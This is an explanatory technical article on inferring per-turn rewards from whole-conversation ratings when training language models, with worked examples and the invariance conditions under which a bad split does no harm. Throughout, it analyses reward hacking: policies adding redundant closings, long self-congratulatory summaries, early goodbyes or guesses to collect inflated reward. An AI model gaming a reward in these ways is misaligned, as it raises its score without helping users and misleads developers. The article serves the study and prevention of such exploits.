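# How policies exploit errors in turn rewards inferred from whole-dialogue ratings

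## What are inferred turn rewards, and how is a model trained on them?

Inferred turn rewards are numbers that a training method assigns to individual messages in a conversation when only the whole conversation has a score. They are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards for them and becomes more likely to repeat the well-rewarded ones. Developers use reinforcement learning to fit large language models to what users want, often by rewarding one reply at a time. But a customer, student or patient usually gives a single rating at the end of a conversation, and that rating doesn't show which of the assistant's messages earned it.

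In a short support conversation, for example, a customer writes that an accounting program won't export a report. The assistant asks which file format the customer needs. The customer wants a spreadsheet, and the assistant names the setting that blocks spreadsheet exports. The customer changes the setting, says the export works and thanks the assistant, which replies with a friendly farewell. In a survey afterward, the customer rates the conversation 9 out of 10.

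This conversation has three turns, where a turn is one assistant message with the preceding conversation as context. The 9 is the dialogue score, the single rating or outcome measure for the whole conversation. A turn reward is the number that one turn receives during training, and redistribution means splitting the dialogue score into turn rewards. One split gives 3 points to the question, 5 to the fix and 1 to the farewell. Another gives them 0, 4 and 5. Both add up to 9, so this one rating gives no reason to prefer either split.

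Training on a split like this uses a dense reward, which gives each turn its own value, while training on the 9 alone uses a sparse reward, which gives one value to the whole dialogue. Both change the policy, which is the language model in training, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next message in a given context. Reward hacking occurs when the training reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. Under the 0–4–5 split, a policy could collect more reward by improving its farewells without helping any customer get a report out sooner.

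Cost is one reason not to have people rate every turn. A deeper reason is that the value of a message can depend heavily on what follows it, as *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) points out. For example, users usually want a direct answer, but when the chatbot lacks the information to answer well, asking a question may be better. A rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reply and the chatbot's next message. Rating the full conversation avoids this problem but creates another, which is how to divide the rating among the turns.

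### Three ways to split a score

Let $\tau$ stand for a conversation with $T$ turns, $s_t$ for the context before turn $t$, $a_t$ for the assistant's message at that turn, and $R(\tau)$ for the dialogue score.

**Regression.** A reward model $r_\phi$ reads a context and a message and outputs a number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ until the numbers for each conversation add up to that conversation's score, as nearly as possible:

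$$L(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\left(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\phi(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of scored conversations. If the model outputs 2, 4 and 1 for the support conversation, their sum is 2 below the rating and the squared error is 4. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to spoken conversations in a method called GELI.

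The formula constrains only the sum of a dialogue's turn rewards, so the model has to learn how turns differ from differences between conversations. If dialogues with a certain kind of message score higher than dialogues without it, the fitted model gives that kind of message a higher reward. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem ill-posed because there are far fewer scores than steps to explain. Turn rewards that fit the scores well can still give a policy little useful guidance.

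Ren and colleagues' remedy is to predict the score from a random subset of $K$ steps, multiplying the subset's sum by $T/K$ to estimate the full sum. This saves computation on long sequences. They also show that the new loss equals the old one plus a penalty on how much the rewards vary within a sequence. At $K=1$, with sequences of equal length and a flexible enough model, the best fit gives each step the average score of the sequences that contain it, divided by $T$. The penalty makes the inferred rewards more stable by assuming that steps in the same sequence deserve similar credit, which is an assumption about the task and is not derived from the scores.

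A variant of regression asks for a running forecast. The model predicts the final score after every turn, and each turn receives the change in the prediction:

$$r_t=\hat R(\text{dialogue up to turn } t)-\hat R(\text{dialogue up to turn } t-1)$$

Suppose the forecast for the support conversation is 5 after the customer's opening complaint, 6 after the clarifying question, 8.5 after the fix and 8.5 after the farewell. The turn rewards are then 1, 2.5 and 0. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea and the term "reward redistribution" for games and other tasks with delayed rewards. It also adds a correction at the end for the difference between the last forecast and the actual rating, which is 0.5 here. The turn rewards, the correction and the initial forecast of 5 add up to the rating of 9. *TRACE* (2026) still uses this approach, crediting the turns of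 tool-using agents with the change in predicted value and keeping the final outcome as a second training signal.

**A language model** can infer turn rewards by reading the finished transcript and its score, then dividing the score among the turns. LLM-GELI, the method in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), prompts the model to pick out the utterances that mattered, give each a positive, negative or zero value, and make the values sum to the session score. Nothing outside the prompt enforces the sum.

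*SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) does not require the turn rewards to sum to the dialogue score. Its labelling model gives each message a weight between 0 and 1, and the turn reward is that weight times the dialogue score. If the conversation scored 9, the question and the fix each get weight 1, and the farewell gets one third, then the turn rewards are 9, 9 and 3, which total 21. Yu and colleagues compare this "direct" scheme with others that give every message the full score, give the full score to one chosen message, or force the weights to sum to one.

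Both methods then fit a smaller reward model to the labels, again by squared error. This step is needed because the labelling model uses the whole conversation, including how it ended, but during training the policy's new message has no ending yet. The reward model uses only the context and the message, so it has to predict the label without the rest of the conversation. In the example, it has to score the clarifying question without the customer's reply, "spreadsheet", or the fact that the fix then worked, both of which were available to the labelling model.

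**An implicit reward.** The last approach gets turn rewards from the probabilities of two language models. One is a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The other, $\pi_\phi$, begins as a language model too, and training adjusts it so that the log-ratio of their probabilities predicts the outcome. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, introduced this form of reward for the steps of mathematical solutions, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, carry it over to conversations in a method called ITPO. The reward for a turn is

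$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. A language model's probability for a text is a product of probabilities for its tokens (words or pieces of words), so the logarithm is a sum, and the reward for the whole conversation falls apart into turns without any extra labelling. Fitting works as in ordinary classification. The turn rewards of a conversation are added up, a sigmoid function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and training pushes the result towards the dialogue score on the same scale.

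Yuan and colleagues prove that the running sum of these rewards up to any point is a kind of average of the final fitted reward over the reference model's possible continuations. This average gives more weight to endings with high reward. It approaches the plain mean when $\beta$ is very large and the reward of the best possible ending when $\beta$ is close to zero. Each turn reward is therefore a change in a forecast, much as in RUDDER. However, the theorem concerns only the fitted reward, and it holds for any pair of language models, including a pair that predicts real ratings poorly.

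The implicit rewards may not add up to the actual dialogue score, so Wang and colleagues also use a normalised version. It converts the rewards into shares that sum to one, then multiplies each share by the actual score. For the support conversation, implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 0 would become shares of about 24, 67 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, or 2.2, 6.0 and 0.8 points. A lower temperature shifts points towards the turn with the highest implicit reward, and a higher one spreads them more evenly.

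### From turn rewards to a changed policy

Most of these methods train the policy with some version of the policy gradient. The policy writes messages, each message receives a weight, and an update changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that messages with positive weights become more probable in their contexts and messages with negative weights less so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general form:

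$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make message $a_t$ more likely after context $s_t$. The size of the weight $\Psi_t$ sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The weight normally includes a subtracted baseline, such as the average reward of other conversations from the same starting point. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the message leaves the expected update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. With a baseline, a turn reward of 3 can make a message less likely if comparable messages earn 4.

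The weight $\Psi_t$ depends on the training method. Whole-dialogue training reinforces each turn by its own reward plus all later rewards in the conversation, so $\Psi_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$ before any baseline. It leaves out earlier rewards because a message cannot affect what came before it. One-turn training reinforces each turn by its own reward only, so $\Psi_t=r_t$. Sparse training gives every turn the dialogue score. For the two splits of the support conversation, the weights before any baseline are as follows.

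| Turn | 3–5–1 split, one-turn | 3–5–1 split, whole-dialogue | 0–4–5 split, one-turn | 0–4–5 split, whole-dialogue | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Fix | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Farewell | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Whole-dialogue training gives the clarifying question a weight of 9 under either split, because all of the conversation's points come at that turn or later. In one-turn training, its weight is just the number of points the split assigns to that turn.

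Some published methods train on each turn's reward alone, others also count later rewards, and some can do either. Yu and colleagues use one-turn training: they split each practice conversation into pairs of context and message and update on each pair separately. Lee and colleagues likewise state their training objective for single responses. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support dialogue, weights a turn by the return from that turn onwards. Wang and colleagues combine their turn rewards with three standard algorithms. Two, RLOO and GRPO, compare a turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in other sampled conversations and ignore later turns. The third, PPO, accounts for later rewards through a separate model that estimates how well a conversation is going.

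One-turn training takes less computation, and a result from Arjona-Medina and colleagues supports it. They prove that if each reward equals, in expectation, the change in the expected final score, then the later rewards average out to zero whatever the current action is. A turn's own reward then carries all the information about its long-run effect, so training can ignore the later rewards. However, the proof applies to one particular policy, and training changes the policy. It also requires the forecasts of the final score to be correct. The forward planning that Lang and colleagues ask for has to come entirely from the turn reward, since nothing else in the update accounts for later turns.

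Most of this training also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much more probable the new policy makes its own messages than the starting model did, on average and on a logarithmic scale. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the usual reason: without the penalty, the policy may drift towards language that the reward model scores highly and that is nonetheless poor or unnatural. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same term as keeping the policy near the data on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are more trustworthy. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common overall, and that much training of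 reasoning models leaves it out.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward, and some exploits require very little movement. If a policy that ends half its conversations with a farewell learns to end all of them that way, with nothing else changed, the penalty is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, before multiplication by $\lambda$.

### Where the scores come from

Two data situations look alike on paper and differ in what a fair comparison between dense and sparse rewards would be.

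In one case, developers have a fixed set of rated dialogues and no way to get ratings for new ones. GELI and LLM-GELI work like this. People held conversations and filled in a survey, but nobody will rate what the policy writes next, so a reward model trained on the old ratings has to score it. A sparse reward, which isn't split across turns, would also have to come from a learned model, one that reads a whole conversation and predicts its score. A policy can exploit that model's errors too, though they may occur in different places from those of a turn-level model.

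In the other situation, every new dialogue receives a score during training. Wang and colleagues have a language model play the user, let the policy converse with it, and score each finished conversation by, for example, checking whether a tutoring session ended in the correct answer. The sparse reward is the outcome measure. Redistributing it across turns adds an inference step, and sparse training would have avoided any harm from a bad split. The outcome measure may also have faults, particularly when it is another language model's opinion, but those faults affect both kinds of training. Fresh scores also make it possible to correct the reward model as the policy changes, which Wang and colleagues do throughout training.

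A study can have access to a scorer and still count as a fixed-data study here. Yu and colleagues, for example, work in a simulated social environment whose evaluator could score any new conversation, but they train their policy on a reward model fitted beforehand to a stored set of labelled dialogues.

### Why one number is a noisy signal

The simplest way to train on freshly scored dialogues is to use the score alone, but this sparse training is noisy. It reinforces every turn in a conversation that scored 9, including the ones that made no difference, and discourages every turn in a conversation that scored 2, including the good ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes the same problem in agents that use software tools, where one wrong call at the third turn and dozens of correct actions after it all receive the same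 penalty. Such errors cancel out over enough conversations, but the number needed grows with the number of turns.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn routine if the distribution of final scores is the same whichever message the policy sends there, and critical otherwise. Suppose the wording of the farewell has no effect on the customer's rating. Under sparse training, the farewell adds nothing to the update on average, because a given wording appears in good and bad conversations alike. But in any single conversation, it still pushes the update in an arbitrary direction. An ideal turn-level weight, equal to the message's true effect on the expected score, would be zero at that turn in every conversation, which would remove that push.

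The size of the gap depends on what Pernot and Retault call decision density, $\rho$, the fraction of turns that are critical. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine turns are added, the ideal turn-level update has a better signal-to-noise ratio by a factor proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$. Its advantage would be about five times larger when one turn in 25 is critical than when every turn is. One score per dialogue can remain competitive even in a long conversation if most turns are critical. The gap also shrinks when the policy sends nearly the same message every time at routine turns, because the score then has little variation to reinforce or discourage.

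This is a best case for dense rewards. It assumes exact knowledge of each turn's effect, which none of the three kinds of redistribution provides. Pernot and Retault find that the gain holds only while the variance of the estimation error stays below the decision density. Their analysis treats that error as noise, but a systematic error is worse because it does not shrink as conversations accumulate. If a reward model overrates warm farewells in every conversation, one-turn training pushes the policy towards them, and more data makes that push steadier.

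## When does an error in a turn reward change what the model learns?

Overrating a message does not always teach a policy to send it. In the support conversation, whole-dialogue training gave the clarifying question a weight of 9 whether the split credited it with 3 points or none. At least one of those splits was wrong, but the error did not change that turn's weight. A few lines of algebra explain why and show which errors do change what the model learns.

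### Why a wrong split can be harmless

Suppose the turn rewards of every conversation add up to its true score. Moving the earlier rewards to the other side of the sum then gives the weight of turn $t$ in whole-dialogue training:

$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T=R(\tau)-(r_1+\dots+r_{t-1})$$

When the policy chooses its message at turn $t$, the earlier rewards are already fixed, so they affect the weight of every possible message equally. The difference in expected weight between two messages is therefore the difference in the true scores they lead to.

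For example, once the customer has said "spreadsheet", the assistant might send the fix and get a rating of 9, or send a vague apology and get a 5. If the clarifying question has already earned 3 points, the remaining reward is 6 after the fix and 2 after the apology. If the question earned nothing, the remaining reward is 9 or 5, so the fix still earns 4 points more than the apology.

The same holds for the policy-gradient update, where the points already earned act as a baseline that does not depend on the message. So if the turn rewards sum to the dialogue score, whole-dialogue training on them moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as sparse training on that score. Individual updates vary less with a good split of the score across turns and can vary more with a bad one.

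Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove a more general version. They call two decision problems return-equivalent if only the rewards differ and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. The best policies are those with the highest expected total, so return-equivalent problems have the same best policies. A redistribution that preserves each episode's total reward always yields a return-equivalent problem, however badly it assigns credit.

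*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* concludes that learning works even with a poor split of the reward. This is a little stronger than its theorem supports, because the theorem identifies the optimum but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The paper acknowledges that convergence to the best policy is hard to prove, since training can settle at a stable point that is not the best one. It also warns that redistribution may introduce "disturbing spurious reward signals". Such a signal arises when the forecast of the final score changes but the true expectation does not, as when the forecast rises half a point after a farewell that changed nothing. The correction at the end subtracts the half point, but the early gain may reinforce the farewell until the policy has been trained on enough endings. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm made learning faster on 32 of 52 Atari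 games and slower on the other 20.

### The same result from reward shaping

An older line of work reaches the same place from another direction. Reward shaping means adding bonuses to a sparse reward to guide learning, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that leaves the best policy alone. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every situation. The bonus for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

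$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With $\gamma=1$, the bonuses along an episode cancel in pairs, and only the last potential minus the first remains. The first is the same for every policy. If the last is always zero, the bonuses shift every policy's expected total by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, write out this proof for language-model agents with a limited number of steps.

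If a split adds up to the correct total and no reward in it depends on later turns, it equals a sparse reward plus bonuses of this kind. The potential is the number of points earned so far, reset to zero at the end. For the 3–5–1 split, the potential runs 0, 3, 8, 0, so the bonuses are +3, +5 and −8. Adding them to the sparse rewards of 0, 0 and 9 gives 3, 5 and 1. For the 0–4–5 split, the potential runs 0, 0, 4, 0, and the same addition gives 0, 4 and 5. The last turn's reward always offsets any excess or shortfall in the earlier rewards.

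*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) turns this into a method for training video-game agents. The method gives almost any bonus during the episode, then subtracts the whole amount at the last step, which leaves the best policy unchanged. But the paper notes that if the bonuses are mostly positive, the final deduction is large, and an agent may at first learn that the late part of an episode is bad and the early part good. The agent eventually unlearns this, but training takes longer.

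*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restricts the guarantee to bonuses added to a task reward that stays in place. A redistribution needs its own proof that it preserves the best policy, and a learned reward that replaces the task reward has no automatic guarantee. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials for language-model agents from groups of runs that pass through the same situation, then uses the differences between them to set the weights in the policy update. The classical theorem does not by itself cover this method, because it concerns fixed potentials whose differences enter the reward.

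### Three conditions

For conversations, the argument needs three things, the invariance conditions:

1. The turn rewards add up to the true dialogue score on every dialogue the policy can produce.
2. Each turn reward depends only on the dialogue so far, including the message it rewards.
3. Training is whole-dialogue, and nothing rescales the turns separately before their rewards are added.

The sum condition doesn't have to hold exactly. The best policy stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by the same positive number, or if the total changes by an amount that depends only on how the conversation began. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* relies on the second fact in a method that splits the score of a single answer among its tokens. Each token receives the change it makes in a reward model's score, so the rewards add up to the score of the finished answer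 minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to it, so subtracting it doesn't change the best policy.

But that policy is best only according to that reward model. When the method trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to answer questions, the average reward-model score reached 5.6, against 4.0 for the same algorithm with an unsplit reward. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The model trained on split rewards won 44.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 31.5, a margin of 13 points. The model trained on the unsplit reward won 38 per cent and lost 25.5, a margin of 12.5 points, so the higher reward-model score barely improved the result. With an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, splitting the reward did increase the margin, from 2 points to 39. Both rewards have the same best policy, so these differences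 also arose because training stopped well short of it.

Discounting complicates the sum condition. With $\gamma=0.9$, a point at the third turn is worth only 0.81 of a point at the first. The 3–5–1 and 0–4–5 splits both add up to 9, but at the start of the conversation the first is worth 8.31 and the second 7.65. The unsplit rating, given at the third turn, is worth 7.29. Moving credit to earlier turns therefore raises the discounted total. For this reason, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires the bonuses to use the same discount as the return, with a potential of zero at the end. Language-model training mostly avoids the problem because nearly all of its software sets $\gamma$ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

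Breaking a condition does not always change what the model learns. The converse that Ng and colleagues prove is only that any other form of bonus can change the best policy in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment. Whether it does so in a given case depends on the size of the bonus. In a one-step example from Yi and Song, submitting the work scores 1 and checking it again scores 0, so a bonus for checking changes the best action only if it is larger than 1.

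### Rewarding each turn on its own

A constructed example shows what happens when training drops the later rewards. A user asks a question that could mean two things. The assistant can ask which one the user means, or guess. Suppose a reward model splits each resulting dialogue's score among its turns as follows.

| Dialogue | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum of turn rewards | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
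| Careful | Clarifying question, −0.1 | Correct answer, +0.6 | Closing, +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hasty | Guess, +0.2 | Closing, +0.4 | none | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The split adds up correctly in both rows, and no reward depends on later turns. But it is a poor account of what each message did, because it gives 0.4 to a closing that any assistant could have written and takes 0.1 from the question that made the correct answer possible.

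At the first turn, the question has a reward of −0.1 and is followed by rewards totalling 1.0, which makes 0.9 for the whole dialogue. The guess has a reward of +0.2 and is followed by 0.4, which makes 0.6. Whole-dialogue training therefore favours the question, but one-turn training favours the guess because it leaves out the later rewards.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the expected sum of later rewards to measure how far a split falls short of their ideal, in which that sum is zero. Choosing between messages requires only that the sum be the same after every message available in a given context. Here, the message with the higher immediate reward has the lower expected sum of later rewards, and the difference is twice the gap in immediate reward.

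The penalty for drifting from the starting model would not stop one-turn training from favouring the guess. Suppose the penalty's strength $\lambda$ is 0.1, the starting model asks half the time and guesses half the time, and the rest of each dialogue is fixed. At the optimum, a reward difference of 0.3 between the two messages changes their odds by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20. One-turn training would therefore produce a policy that guesses about 95 per cent of the time, while whole-dialogue training would produce one that asks about 95 per cent of the time.

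Rescaling each turn's rewards separately can do similar harm, even when training counts later rewards. Many recipes standardise rewards by subtracting the mean of a group and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising whole-dialogue totals keeps their order. In the example, standardising each turn position separately changes the first-turn rewards to −1 for the question and +1 for the guess, and the second-turn rewards to +1 for the answer and −1 for the hasty closing. The careful dialogue's third turn is the only one at its position, so its reward becomes 0. Both dialogues now total 0, so their totals no longer reflect the difference in quality.

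Subtracting the mean without dividing is even worse. The careful dialogue then totals −0.05 and the hasty one +0.05, because the subtraction removes all of the 0.4 that only the longer dialogue received at its third turn. Training can safely subtract a baseline from the finished weight, but subtracting it from individual rewards before they are added penalizes each extra turn.

Nonlinear transformations of turn rewards raise the same issue. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents in simulated environments that supply turn rewards, and one of several ways it tries processing them is an exponential mapping meant to preserve small positive progress. If a mapping raises small rewards proportionally more than large ones, two steps worth 0.3 each will earn more in total than one step worth 0.6. The policy can then increase its reward by splitting the same help into smaller pieces.

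### When the total is wrong

Whole-dialogue training protects against credit given to the wrong turn, but not against credit that should not have been given at all. Suppose the reward model in the example also gives 0.4 for a second closing, and a conversation can have at most three turns. Adding a second closing to the hasty dialogue raises its total reward to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.0. Even whole-dialogue training then favors it over the careful dialogue, which gets 0.9, although the hasty dialogue's true score is still 0.6.

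A longer turn limit would not help. Each extra turn adds one more closing to both dialogues, and the hasty one stays 0.1 ahead because it uses one fewer turn on the user's problem. But a smaller error would have been harmless. If the second closing earned a reward below 0.3, the careful dialogue would still score higher at a limit of three turns.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the shaping paper, recounts a well-known reinforcement learning case of this kind. A simulated cyclist received a bonus for progress towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential-based bonus, moving away would have removed as much reward as moving closer had added. Yang and colleagues describe another well-known case, a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the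 same items, and never finished the race. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, repeated bonuses are the main danger because they can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus that an agent can collect only once does not build up, but it can still change which course of action looks best.

If the total is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every dialogue the policy can produce, the policy that maximises the wrong total falls at most $2\varepsilon$ short of the best true expected score. This is because the expected total can be up to $\varepsilon$ too high for the policy that training picks and up to $\varepsilon$ too low for the best policy. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and the loss is 0.3.

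This bound depends on the worst dialogue the policy can reach, but regression minimises the average error on dialogues already collected. If none of those dialogues contains a second goodbye, the training loss does not include the model's error on double goodbyes. A close fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that the sum condition will hold once the policy starts to change.

Running forecasts can break the condition in a less obvious way. The changes between forecasts add up to the last forecast minus the first. Without a correction at the end, the policy is therefore trained to maximise the final forecast, and it gains from any ending that raises this forecast above the actual rating. If we treat the forecasts as potentials, the problem is that the last potential is not zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this can change which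 policy is best whenever episodes end in states with different potentials, and credits Grześ with the standard fix, which sets the final potential to zero.

A developer can make a new conversation's turn rewards add up to its actual score only if that conversation is scored, because the correction consists of adding the difference at the end. When the developer has only a fixed set of rated dialogues, the total for a new conversation is only as accurate as the reward model.

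Some schemes omit the condition by design. The direct scheme of Yu and colleagues gave the support conversation turn rewards totalling 21 on a rating of 9. Under whole-dialogue training, a fourth turn with full weight would add another 9 without making the customer any happier. Yu and colleagues avoid this exploit by training on one turn at a time, without adding up the rewards, but their scheme still allows the exploit in which the guess gets a higher reward than the question.

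### When a turn's share depends on what comes later

Turn rewards can also mislead whole-dialogue training even when they add up exactly to the dialogue's score. Suppose the assistant has given a good answer and has one message left. Ending with a plain goodbye leads to a score of 0.9, while ending with a long summary of how helpful the assistant has been leads to 0.8, because the summary wastes the user's time. A language model then reads each finished dialogue and divides the score between the two messages. In the first dialogue, it gives 0.8 to the answer and 0.1 to the goodbye. In the second, it gives 0.4 to each message, because the summary makes the ending look substantial.

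Both totals are correct, but at the last turn the summary earns 0.4 and the goodbye 0.1, so training favours the summary. The summary also lowers the earlier answer's reward from 0.8 to 0.4. Whole-dialogue training leaves earlier rewards out of a turn's weight on the assumption that a message cannot change them. That assumption is false here, so a message can raise its own reward by lowering an earlier one.

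The return-equivalence theorem still holds in this case. The policy that says goodbye has the higher total reward. The problem is that the update uses only part of that total. Giving every turn the full total would fix this, but that is the same as sparse training.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if no reward depends on later events. They note that look-ahead advice, a form of shaping whose bonus depends on the next action, is not causal, so it cannot directly guide the choice of the current action. They also prefer to measure each step's contribution by the change in a forecast, partly because two other methods use information from later in the sequence. The proof in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* requires the same assumption, called "future-agnostic" there. The paper also describes a shaping scheme with bonuses based on future actions, which its inventors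 believed preserved the best policy until Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it does so only for the first action of an episode.

Work on conversations often divides the score after the fact. In one baseline tested by Wang and colleagues, a language model analyses the conversation and gives each turn a normalised share of the outcome. Their own normalised rewards also divide up the score. For the support conversation, implicit rewards of 1, 2 and 0 became 2.2, 6.0 and 0.8 points. If a warmer farewell had an implicit reward of 2 instead of 0, and the rating stayed at 9, the points would become 1.4, 3.8 and 3.8. The fix would lose more than a third of its reward although neither the fix nor the rating had changed.

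Fitting a smaller reward model to such labels stops a turn's reward from depending on later turns, since this model takes only the context and the message as input. But the rewards may then no longer add up to the dialogue's true score. Suppose half the rated dialogues end with the goodbye and half with the summary. The fitted model gives the answer its average label, 0.6, and gives the endings 0.1 and 0.4 as before. The totals are now 0.7 with the goodbye and 1.0 with the summary, while the true scores are 0.9 and 0.8. The average total across the data is still correct, at 0.85, so checking averages would not reveal the error. The summary still gets a higher reward than the goodbye, and the error is now in each dialogue's total rather than in how that total is divided among the turns.

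### Random and systematic errors

Not every inaccuracy gives the policy something to exploit. One customer might rate a conversation 7 when a more cheerful one would have rated it 9. Such differences average out if they are unrelated to the assistant's messages and vary from one conversation to the next. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow for this in their definition of redistribution, where the rewards of a sequence may match either its actual return or its expected return.

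Random error slows training down. Suppose each dialogue's total in the example has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than three times the true gap of 0.3 between the careful and the hasty dialogue. It then takes about 90 dialogues of each kind to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.15, half the gap. With enough data, the careful dialogue still has the higher average total, which it would not with the second closing.

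A non-linear transformation of the reward can turn noise into bias. Suppose one message always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5. After a square-root transformation, the steady message averages 0.71 and the variable one still averages 0.5, so the policy learns to prefer the steady message for no reason a user would recognise.

Errors in a fitted reward model often begin as chance patterns in the data. For example, a few satisfied customers may have happened to receive a farewell with an exclamation mark. The model then gives the same inflated reward every time that message appears in the same context, so training selects for the error. If 100 possible closings are equally good, and the model's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring closing will be overrated by about 0.25 on average. With 1,000 closings,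 it will be overrated by about 0.32. Even if no single error is large, a policy that finds this closing raises its reward without improving quality, which is by definition reward hacking.

Yang and colleagues argue that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer degrees of freedom, and that every added component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward. The survey also reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that adding up step rewards is a main cause of hacking when a learned model scores each step of a solution. Both points fit the selection effect. When a reward model makes separate errors at each turn, the policy has a new chance at each turn to find an overrated message, and whole-dialogue training adds up the excess rewards. Both points apply less well to a dense reward that meets the invariance conditions, because it has the same best policies as the sparse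 reward.

Even a systematic error may change what the model learns under one form of training but not the other. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 to every message sent after the user has said thank you, regardless of content. This doesn't affect one-turn training, because all the candidate messages get the same bonus. Whole-dialogue training passes the bonus back to earlier turns and reinforces whatever led the user to say thanks, which could be a confident guess that the user hasn't checked yet.

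| Error in the turn rewards | One-turn training | Whole-dialogue training |
|---|---|---|
| Credit moves between turns, the total stays right and no reward depends on later turns | Can reverse a choice | No effect on the best policy |
| Every message in a certain context gets the same bonus | No effect | Favours earlier messages that lead to that context |
| One kind of message gets a bonus wherever it appears | Favours that message | Favours that message and repeating it |
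| Fresh random error with an average of zero | Slower learning | Slower learning |

Switching from one-turn to whole-dialogue training therefore removes some exploits and creates others. It is a clear improvement when the totals are reliable. When a reward model supplies the totals for unrated conversations, one-turn training at least keeps an error at a late turn from spreading to all earlier turns.

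## Why do pleasantries, final summaries and agreeable openings receive credit they did not earn?

In rated conversations, an assistant usually says goodbye after the problem is solved and the user has thanked it, so farewells and high ratings occur together even if no user gives a higher rating because of the farewell. The same is true of summaries of a working solution and cheerful replies to cheerful users. A method that infers turn rewards from such data can easily treat this association as causal. The association has several causes, and not all of them are faults in how the method redistributes the rating across turns.

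### A closing comes after the news

A forecast-based method such as RUDDER credits each turn with the change in the predicted score since the previous turn. Because the customer replies between assistant messages, that change also reflects whatever the reply revealed. In the first forecast for the support conversation, the prediction stayed at 8.5 from the fix to the farewell, which would be right only if the customer's thanks added no information about the score.

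Suppose instead that the fix works for only half of such customers. The forecast might be 6 after the clarifying question and 7.5 after the fix. It might then reach 9 after the farewell, because by then the customer has confirmed that the export works. The fix and the farewell get 1.5 points each. If the export had still failed, the forecast might have dropped back to 6 by the assistant's next message, and that message would have received −1.5 even if it was a sensible second attempt.

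If the forecasts are right, this does no harm on average, because every message the assistant could send after the customer's thanks gets the same bonus of 1.5.

If farewells always follow good news and second attempts always follow bad news, a reward model can fit these numbers equally well by crediting the 1.5 points to the customer's "it works" or to the assistant's "goodbye". If it credits the goodbye, it will overrate a goodbye sent to a customer whose export still fails and underrate the second attempt that this customer needs. One-turn training on these rewards would then teach the policy to close the conversation too early.

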